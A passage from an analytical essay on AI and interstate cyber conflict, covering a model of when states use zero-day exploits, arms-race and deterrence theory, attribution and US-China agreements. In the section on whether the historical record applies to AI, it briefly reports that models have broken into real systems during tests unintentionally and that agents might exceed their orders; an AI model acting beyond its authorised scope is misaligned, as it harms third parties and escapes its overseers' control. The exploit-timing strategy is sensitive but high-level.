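V = qG ÷ [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

For a worked example, let a fair die decide the stakes each year, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.2. A state that acts on a 4, 5 or 6 does so half the time and gains 5 on average. If P is 0.95, then V = 2.5 ÷ (0.145 + 0.3375), or about 5.2. The same sum for every threshold gives:

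| Lowest roll on which the state acts | Chance of acting in a year | Average gain | V if P = 0.95 | V if P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 4.71 | **4.39** |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | **5.18** | 3.91 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.95 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 3.88 | 1.92 |

When P falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the best threshold falls from 4 to 2 and V falls from about 5.2 to 4.4. The rule gives the same thresholds. When P is 0.95, using the exploit reduces expected future value by 0.9 × 0.75 × 5.18, or about 3.5, so the lowest roll worth taking is 4. When P is 0.6, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.4 × 4.39, or about 1.6, so the lowest roll worth taking is 2.

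If a state kept waiting for a 4 after persistence had fallen, it would have a 29 per cent chance of losing the exploit without ever using it. Acting on a 2 reduces that chance to 7 per cent. The state becomes less patient because an exploit it saves is now less likely to still work later.

In international politics a few events matter far more than the rest, and Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the die's payoffs to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same values of w and S, the state should wait for stakes of at least 16 when P is 0.95 and at least 8 when P is 0.6. At the lower P it still holds back in half of all years, although the exploit's value, V, is a third lower. When stakes are this uneven, a shorter life therefore takes more from an exploit's value but has less effect on when the state uses it. Criminals who steal card numbers face much the same stakes every day, so they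 should use an exploit at once and for as long as it works.

### What AI does to each number

Defenders' AI lowers persistence. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 more than 100,000 flaws had been published that year, over twice the total for 2025. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, predicts that every serious intelligence service will scramble as patches cut off its sources. If the state knows that a fix is coming next week, it is about as likely to lose the exploit by waiting as by using it, so P − S is about zero and any gain justifies an attack.

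AI may also lower stealth, which has the opposite effect. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from little more than a rumour of what the flaw was about. A victim who knows only which program an intruder came through might use AI to find the flaw in the same way. If S fell from 0.2 to zero while P stayed at 0.6, the future value lost by using the exploit in the die example would rise from about 1.6 to 2.0, and the state would be slightly more careful with it.

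Attackers' AI makes exploits easier to replace. The model assumes that a lost exploit is gone for good, but it is easy to extend. Suppose the state can have another one ready by next year at a cost c, which is less than V. Losing the exploit then costs c instead of V, and the rule becomes

s > w(P − S)c

If c is 1, the state loses about 0.7 by using the exploit when P is 0.95 and 0.4 when P is 0.6. It acts on every roll in both cases, so it attacks more often over small matters, but a fall in persistence no longer gives it a reason to hurry. Lohn makes the same argument, that attackers who expect to create what they need when they need it feel less pressure to use what they have and less need to break in ahead of time.

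If defenders fix most of the flaws, attackers have fewer exploits to use. The few that survive are ones that defenders' AI has missed, so they probably have high persistence, and their owners cannot easily replace them. Under the model, the best choice is then to save them for something important, as it was before AI.

| Situation | P | Can the state replace a lost exploit? | Cost of using it | Acts on |
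|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people searching | 0.95 | No | 3.5 | 4 or more |
| Defenders' AI is ahead | 0.6 | No | 1.6 | 2 or more |
| Both sides have good AI | 0.6 | Yes, at a cost of 1 | 0.4 | Any roll |
| Few flaws left | 0.95 | No | 3.5 | 4 or more, with few exploits |

Which effect dominates depends mainly on whether a state can replace exploits as fast as it loses them. The pressure to use exploits before they expire should be greatest on a state with a large old stockpile and no model as good as the defenders'. Many states were in that position in the months after Project Glasswing began. The pressure should ease once they get comparable models, unless something else takes longer to rebuild, such as the false accounts and identities that attackers work through, which Lohn mentions and which can be slow to establish. Draining should matter most in browsers and other software that comes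 close to saturation. For a device that never gets a patch, S and P are both close to 1, so the owner of an exploit can use it freely.

### Saudi Aramco and the other original cases

On 15 August 2012 a program later named Shamoon began erasing data on computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. It spread to about 30,000 workstations but did not reach the systems that control oil production, which were on separate networks. American officials blamed Iran, whose nuclear programme Stuxnet had attacked.

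Axelrod and Iliev count this as a success for their model. They rate the attack's stealth as low, which would normally be a reason to wait, because the company noticed it at once and, by the account they cite, had cleaned up within four days. But mistakes in the program suggested haste. They presume that Iran's leaders felt they had to show people at home and abroad that they were not passive, and the model predicts immediate use when the stakes are high enough.

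This is a weak test of the model because nobody measured the stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev infer them partly from the attack that the stakes are meant to explain. The low stealth is also doubtful, because stealth in the model means that a tool still works after it is used, not that it goes unnoticed. Shamoon still worked after it became widely known. In November 2016, attackers spread a largely unchanged version using stolen passwords and erased computers at several Saudi organisations.

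Two of the other cases have similar problems. Stuxnet fits the model because it relied on several zero-days at once, which made it likely to expire, and it stayed hidden for 17 months. Chinese espionage against American companies was constant when little was at stake, which Axelrod and Iliev explain by either low persistence or high stealth. Both explanations are consistent with the model, so the case can hardly count against it.

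The fourth case is a trade restriction rather than a cyberattack. In September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used up a lasting advantage on a small dispute and should have waited. But in April 2025 China restricted rare earths again, and some foreign carmakers had to pause production. The threat had remained much more effective after its first use than they expected, so the earlier decision may not have been a mistake.

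They also predicted that as the market in zero-days grew, more people would search for them, exploits would expire sooner, owners would use them sooner, and prices would fall. AI should have the same effects because it also increases searching. The evidence on timing fits the prediction. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a public dataset of 3,549 flaws and their exploits, in which the share of flaws with an exploit at or before disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018. However, much of that rise came before AI agents, and the data include exploits that researchers published but nobody used in an attack. Prices rose instead of falling. In 2014 the best exploits reportedly sold for over $100,000, and ten years later the broker Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone. Better-protected phones probably raised prices by more than the extra searching lowered them.

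### How states have behaved as fixes approached

A better test is how attackers behave when they may know a fix is close. Early in 2021, a group that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state was quietly using four zero-days in Exchange, Microsoft's email server. In the last days of February, shortly before Microsoft released a patch on 2 March, that group and several others began breaking into servers on a huge scale. In July 2025, Microsoft saw Chinese state groups trying to exploit flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, the day before it released a patch. Both cases look as if the threshold for using an exploit fell to zero, so that any target was worth attacking, but they don't prove it because outsiders don't know whether the attackers had advance warning.

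States also seem to save some attacks for when the stakes are high. In June 2025, within a week of Israel's first air strikes on Iran, a group widely believed to have links to Israel said it had destroyed data at Iran's Bank Sepah, and it took about $90 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The group may have been holding that access in reserve, or may have obtained it only after the war began.

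Soon after Anthropic announced Glasswing, a forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, asked whether states would rush to use their exploits. It gave several reasons they might not, each corresponding to a number in the model. Mythos Preview might not find the flaws that states value most, in which case P would stay high. The rare important uses might still be worth waiting for. And a state that expected to get similar AI soon would value its existing exploits less, which means a low c.

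Mosk's count of zero-days used against the companies with early access, only about four a month, shows no rush so far. These are the right exploits to look at, since attackers had developed most of them before the launch. But with so few cases, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. They also mix criminals with states and leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers could have used their remaining zero-days faster while defenders removed others, leaving the total about the same. The count is therefore evidence against a large, careless rush, but it does little to rule out a small, quiet one.

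### Getting in and getting permission

An attack needs more than an exploit. Smeets follows the security scholar Herbert Lin in listing three requirements: a flaw, a way to reach it, and code that does something once inside. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that stolen passwords, phishing or a recruited insider may be cheaper and more reliable than a zero-day. Axelrod and Iliev allow for this, because their "resource" can include an insider or a trick as well as an exploit, but the numbers then have to describe the whole operation. If the exploit takes a week to replace but the way into a power company takes a year, losing the operation sets the attacker back closer to a year than a week.

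A state can also use an exploit that may soon expire to get into a network now, steal some passwords, and wait there, an option the model leaves out. A later patch closes the original way in but does not remove the intruder. American agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some infrastructure companies for at least five years, largely by logging in with real accounts. Faster patching may therefore lead states to break in earlier but not to do damage earlier.

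Axelrod and Iliev also simplify by treating each year's stakes as independent of the last, but in a crisis today's stakes are a good guide to tomorrow's. Smeets would rather model a cyberweapon like a financial option that its owner can exercise at any time, with a value that changes gradually but may suddenly collapse if someone else uses the same flaw. A state that expects a dispute to get worse would then have a reason to wait a few more days, even with an exploit that might not last the year.

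Militaries often plan too slowly to use an exploit that is about to expire. Commanders need to study the target, and lawyers and ministers have to approve the attack. In 2011 American officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences but decided against it, reportedly in part because there was too little time to prepare. If an attack takes six months to plan, an exploit with a 95 per cent chance of lasting a year has a 97 per cent chance of lasting until the attack is ready. For an exploit with a 60 per cent chance of lasting a year, that falls to 77 per cent. Lohn expects AI to shorten the technical work much more than the political decisions. A ministry that learns on Friday of a patch due on Tuesday will probably miss its chance, while an intelligence service with standing permission to spy, or a contractor working for one, can act over the weekend.

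## Whether states are in an arms race, and whether it could escalate

When defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws, a state can lose exploits that relied on those flaws. It can buy better AI to find new exploits, and a rival that notices may do the same. Officials and journalists often call this an arms race. The term fits only if each side builds up because the other does. Two states can also build up for their own separate reasons, and then one holding back would not slow the other.

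### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. Let x and y be the two states' levels of arms. Then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels grow. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms α and β measure how much the cost of a state's own arms holds it back. The grievance terms g and h measure how strongly each state is driven to arm whatever its rival does, and are negative if the state is content.

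If the first state adds one unit of arms, the second eventually adds l/β units in response, and the first then adds k/α for each of those. The responses shrink from round to round only if kl/αβ is less than 1, so arms can settle at a steady level only if

αβ > kl

In the table, both states start with 20 units and have a grievance of 10.

| Year | Reaction 0.3, restraint 0.5 | Reaction 0.5, restraint 0.3 |
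|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 39 | 140 |
| 10 | 46 | 467 |
| 20 | 49 | 3,772 |

In the first case, αβ is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, and arms level off at 50. Swapping the two values makes arms grow without limit.

States can end up in an arms race without hostile intentions. Suppose the states in the second case are content, with g and h at −5. If each starts with 30 units, each has 62 after ten years and 298 after twenty. If each starts with 20, they disarm completely in about eight years. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, quotes Richardson's view that much of what people call aggressive intent is defensiveness.

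Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fitted the predicted straight line very well, but there were only four of them. Richardson had also added the two alliances' budgets together, so the slope of the line gives only the difference between reaction and restraint, about 0.73 a year, and does not show that either alliance was reacting to the other.

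Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that this problem is general, because growth driven entirely from inside each country can look the same as mutual reaction. In the table's second case, two states would follow exactly the same path if they ignored each other but their arms industries added 0.2 units a year for every unit they already had. Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan's military spending from 1962 to 1997 fitted better than most, but the pattern broke down around the time both tested nuclear weapons.

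### Whether America and China are reacting to each other

Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, asked for $5 million for a new AI project in its 2026 budget, out of a research budget of $1.3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command proposes $5M AI Initiative for 2026 budget*. For 2027 it asked for $138 million. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) quotes budget documents that justify the money partly by China's heavy investment in AI, which is consistent with the US reacting to China.

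Other details fit an arms race less well. Well before the recent leap in models' hacking skills, Congress passed a law for the 2023 budget year that required Cyber Command to plan for AI. The command expects its AI spending to fall to $47 million by 2030, whereas spending in an unstable race would keep growing. Even the $138 million is less than 2 per cent of the $7.7 billion that MeriTalk reports for all American military cyber operations. These figures leave out secret programmes, which could be much larger.

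China publishes no comparable figure. Its official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. This steady growth suggests that China is reacting little to particular American steps, but the total is almost no guide to its cyber operations. Before Mythos Preview, China had already said in its 2019 defence white paper that it expected AI to change warfare, and its military had made the Cyberspace Force a separate branch in April 2024.

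Chinese officials have since taken notice of the American models. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports private fears that the model could become an offensive weapon. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, publicly named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of growing danger to Chinese infrastructure. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said in June that it had built its own version of Mythos, but it admitted that the system was less powerful on its own, according to *China claims to have developed AI ‘cyber nuclear weapon’* (Titcomb, 2026). Qihoo also has a commercial interest in making the claim.

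Much of the capability comes from companies that compete for customers. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, told Congress in April that the private sector was leading the development of the technology. Anthropic offered $100 million of free model use through Project Glasswing, nearly as much as Cyber Command's entire AI funding request. In China, state-linked hackers have adopted models that companies released to the public. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw such groups more than double their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work.

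The evidence therefore supports calling this an arms race only in a weak sense. The two governments clearly react to each other in their statements and somewhat in their spending, but most of the growth in capability would probably continue if they stopped reacting. Rivalry does contribute to that growth, because it is one reason both governments support their AI companies. But an agreement that covered only military budgets would not limit the main source of growth.

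### Why defence can look like preparation for attack

In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that this problem is severe in cyberspace. A state breaks into a rival's networks to learn what the rival is planning. If the rival discovers the intruder reading its files, it has no reliable way to tell whether the intruder also plans to erase them.

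Leaked NSA documents describe one such operation, in which the agency broke into computers used by a Chinese group that was spying on the American military. The NSA learned about the group's targets and could warn them, but to the Chinese side the operation was a foreign intrusion.

The American and Chinese governments now accuse each other of preparing sabotage. Sutton says that China has placed the means of disruption inside American infrastructure. In *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accuses the NSA of doing the same at the centre that keeps China's official time. Both accusations could be true, and each government could still believe it is acting defensively.

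AI makes intentions harder to read because the same system can be used for both attack and defence. Cyber Command's AI project includes choosing targets for attack as well as analysing malicious software found on friendly networks. A foreign analyst who sees the budget cannot tell which use will matter more. Repairs are easier to interpret because when Glasswing's partners fix Windows or Firefox, Chinese users get the fix too. However, China cannot inspect the model that found the flaw.

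In the 1978 article that set out the usual form of the offence-defence balance, Robert Jervis classified situations by whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell the two apart. The examples in the table are from cyberspace.

| | Others can recognise defence | Defence looks like attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Example: strong public ciphers | States alarm each other but can still be fairly safe. Example: well-guarded networks, if AI helps their defenders more |
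| **Attack has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show their intentions but may still need to prepare for attack. Example: replacing abandoned devices | States have the most reason to arm and to strike first. Example: rival intruders in poorly protected power grids |

Each of Jervis's four categories describes a whole strategic situation, but in cyberspace the same two countries can be in all four at once. Policy can also move a system from one category to another. A government that uses AI to find flaws makes its defence visible if it publishes the repairs, but if it keeps the flaws secret, it gains a means of attack that it cannot show to be harmless.

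### Why better detection can weaken deterrence

A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the victim is likely to identify the attacker, a task investigators call *attribution*. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence.

In their model, several states may attack one defender. The defender sees uncertain evidence, estimates how likely each state is to be guilty, and retaliates if it is sure enough. When one state becomes more aggressive, the others can attack more safely because the defender is likely to blame the aggressive one. Alexander Wolitzky told MIT News that if America's first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity".

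One of their examples has two possible attackers, A and B, and a defender who retaliates only when more than 75 per cent sure. The defender then gets a better detector, which catches every attack by A but makes a third of them look like B's.

| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by A that go unnoticed | 1 in 3 | None |
| Attacks by B that go unnoticed | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that an attack that looks like A's is A's | 76% | 67% |
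| Chance that an attack that looks like B's is B's | 100% | 50% |
| Defender retaliates | Yes, in both cases | Never |
| A attacks when it has the chance | 80% of the time | Always |
| B attacks when it has the chance | 50% of the time | Always |

With the new detector, an attack that looks like B's may well be A's, so the defender stops punishing B for such attacks. B then attacks at every opportunity. This makes B a more likely suspect in attacks that look like A's, so the defender is no longer sure enough to punish A either.

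Learning what conclusive evidence looks like can also hurt the defender. Suppose investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses. If an attack then comes from North Korean computers without that code, they may doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the paper's example, the attacker's chance of attacking rises from a quarter to a third.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the defender in the first example were willing to retaliate at 60 per cent confidence, A would still have to fear punishment. Baliga and colleagues also identify improvements that always help, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks without mistaking one attacker for another. A government buying AI to detect attacks should also ask how often the system will blame the wrong state.

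Mistakes of this kind can come close to causing military action. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders took data from American military computers. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### What AI does to the evidence

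Investigators often recognise a group by habits such as coding style, language, favourite tools and working hours. An AI agent that writes the code and works around the clock removes many of these clues. In July 2026, an attacker ran up to eight agents against Taiwan's government for four days. Lee reports that they broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli company that described the attack could not determine which model the agents used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack without naming a source. Attacks like this, which the defender detects but cannot confidently attribute, are the troublesome case in Baliga and colleagues' model.

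Attackers who use AI can also leave evidence, because a company that runs a closed model can see what its users ask for. Martin reports that Anthropic traced a search for zero-days to a Chinese-speaking group and identified two of its members as students at a university in Hunan. No outsider has these records when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. Lee adds that the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of their products.

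Older kinds of evidence also remain useful. In August 2026 the American government seized internet domains from a contractor group that it linked to China's security ministry and military. The group had operated since 2018, and the case rested on its infrastructure and business connections, which AI does not hide. AI may also help attackers plant false clues, but the agents in Balassone and colleagues' experiments made little use of the methods that the spies they were supposed to imitate use to disguise themselves. AI has probably weakened the evidence in an attack's code more than the evidence investigators get from payments, informants or their own spying.

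### Responding at machine speed

Cyber Command says in its budget documents that it needs AI to respond faster than people can. Speed is clearly useful for defence inside one's own network. An agent that wrongly disconnects a server can cause serious harm, but the server's owner can usually reconnect it. An automatic attack on somebody else's network is much more dangerous because the victim may retaliate.

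Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents, said in 2014 that the agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that could strike back against cyberattacks without a person's approval. The NSA never confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other countries, so the system might hit an innocent one.

Even a very accurate system for automatic retaliation would make mistakes, because it would have to judge so many intrusion attempts. Taiwan recorded 2.63 million attempts a day against its government in 2025, or about 960 million in the year. If a system wrongly judged one attempt in a billion to justify retaliation, it would launch a mistaken attack about once a year. If the other side had a similar system, that system could strike back before anyone on either side had looked at the evidence.

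Financial markets have had trouble with automatic systems that react to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading programs were responding to one another's sales. A safeguard then stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Leaders can usually wait much longer to retaliate against a cyberattack than against a nuclear one. In a nuclear crisis, they may fear that incoming missiles will destroy their own weapons within half an hour. A state under cyberattack can generally disconnect its systems first and retaliate days later, after checking who was responsible. It would have less time if the attack threatened its ability to respond at all, for instance by disabling military communications. Separate backup links would reduce that danger without requiring an automatic counterattack.

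### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

Past cyberattacks have caused little escalation. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open military force, and Western governments answered NotPetya mainly with sanctions and criminal charges.

Public attitudes may be part of the reason. In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional one, even when the damage was the same. Schneider had seen similar restraint in war games at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players representing the government were reluctant to use cyberattacks early in a crisis and often did not respond to those they suffered.

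Surveys and war games cannot reproduce the pressures of a real emergency, but the war in Ukraine gives some support to their findings. About an hour before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member, but NATO did not treat it as an act of war. In December 2023, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence disrupted the Ukrainian phone company Kyivstar, which had about 24 million customers, and the fighting continued much as before.

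Cyberattacks inside Ukraine are weak evidence about escalation, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war. NATO's restraint is more informative. Lohn notes that Russia mostly preferred conventional weapons, which suggests that cyberattacks were less useful than many people had expected. Sutton attributes this partly to Ukraine's defences, which had improved with help from the United States and private companies.

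Some scholars even think cyber operations can prevent war. Lohn cites Healey and Jervis's description of them as a "pressure release valve" that lets a government act against a rival without using bombs. But cyber operations do not always take the place of bombs. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

### Whether the record applies to AI

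Kreps and Schneider found that survey respondents favored restraint even when the damage was severe, and this should also hold for AI attacks. But their respondents knew who was responsible. A government facing an AI attack might have several suspects, or might not know whether an agent had gone beyond its orders. Several companies' models have already broken into real systems during tests without anyone intending it.

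The risk of war also depends on how many cyberattacks states carry out. As an invented example, suppose states had carried out 300 serious attacks in twenty years and none had led to war. We couldn't tell from that record whether the risk per attack was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. If AI let states carry out 300 every year, the lower risk would mean a war about every 33 years on average, and the higher risk would mean one about every three years. So a record without war can stop being reassuring if attacks become much more frequent.

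Maschmeyer expects conflict between states to become less intense, because AI makes well-guarded networks harder to attack. But attackers who rarely succeed may gamble on one dramatic strike and unintentionally escalate a conflict. The pressure to use exploits before they stop working could make this more tempting.

Ordinary spying and isolated sabotage will therefore probably continue without leading to war, as they have in the past. The past is a much poorer guide to a crisis over Taiwan in which one side used AI to disable many ports, power companies and military suppliers at once. No state has done that, so nobody knows whether states would still show their usual restraint.

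### The case for constant contact

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong model for most of cyberspace. Nuclear deterrence works when nobody uses the weapons, but states hack each other every day and gain from many small intrusions that no single threat of retaliation would prevent. They say a state should therefore keep disrupting its rivals' operations and looking for its own weaknesses. Rivals learn by experience which acts the other side will tolerate, a situation Fischerkeller and Harknett call "agreed competition".

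Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018 under the name *persistent engagement*. It involves entering rivals' networks and, when allies invite it, sending teams to search their networks for intruders. Sutton took the same position in testimony, saying that the military must operate every day and that defence alone is "no longer sufficient".

In *The Cyber Gap*, a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi (2026) find that American operations disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and that attempts to deter China did not change its behaviour. They still recommend more such operations and better defences. This is consistent with their findings, since China might have achieved more without the disruption. But the same reasoning makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the policy.

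Agreed competition also depends on each side understanding the other's actions. Searching an ally's network by invitation alarms a rival much less than entering the rival's own network. The limits of this competition could become harder to learn if AI agents act faster, in more places and with tools that anyone can download. Governments could help by keeping agents away from systems where a mistake could kill people, even when those systems are easy to enter.

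### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from using AI to gain dominance. If one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate, the others would have strong reason to stop it. They could begin by secretly disrupting the training of its models and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none should try. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that something like it already exists.

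Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as clearly as the nuclear one. AI progresses gradually, so a rival might not see the decisive step in time, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also questioned whether sabotage would delay AI development enough. Even Stuxnet, one of the most elaborate cyberattacks ever, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. AI companies can limit the delay by keeping copies of a model and moving training to another data centre.

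Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear limits, and that uncertainty can make states cautious. That is true of some nuclear threats, but a state that cannot tell how far its rival has got may also attack too early. The sabotaged state would have to decide whether the sabotage was a limited warning or the start of a war. The threat is most credible against a few very large, visible data centres, and much less so against work on better algorithms, which needs no distinctive building.

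### Agreements that nobody can easily check

China and the United States have begun to discuss these risks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a separate dialogue on AI was to meet by November.

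AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes a further understanding from that month's meeting in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If this applies to cyber operations, it could rule out automatic retaliation. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A person with only two seconds to approve an AI's recommendation would be involved in the decision but wouldn't have time to assess it.

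Neither side could easily check whether the other was complying with an agreement to limit cyberweapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched, but an exploit is a file, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that there are no others. A state that showed its exploits to inspectors would reveal the flaws they rely on, which the other side could then fix or use. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, but an AI searching for flaws to repair looks much like one searching for flaws to exploit. Inspectors would miss smaller operations altogether, since AI agents can attack a network very cheaply.

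Limiting what states do may be easier than limiting what they own, because victims can sometimes observe a violation. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their own companies. The security company FireEye saw far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups over the following months, but the decline had started about a year before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it. China now wants new rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Under such rules, as under the 2015 agreement, a government could deny an attack that nobody can attribute with confidence.

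The new incident channel does not depend on inspections. If an American AI agent spread from its target into a Chinese hospital, a quick admission and technical help could prevent mistaken retaliation. For this to work, China would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary.
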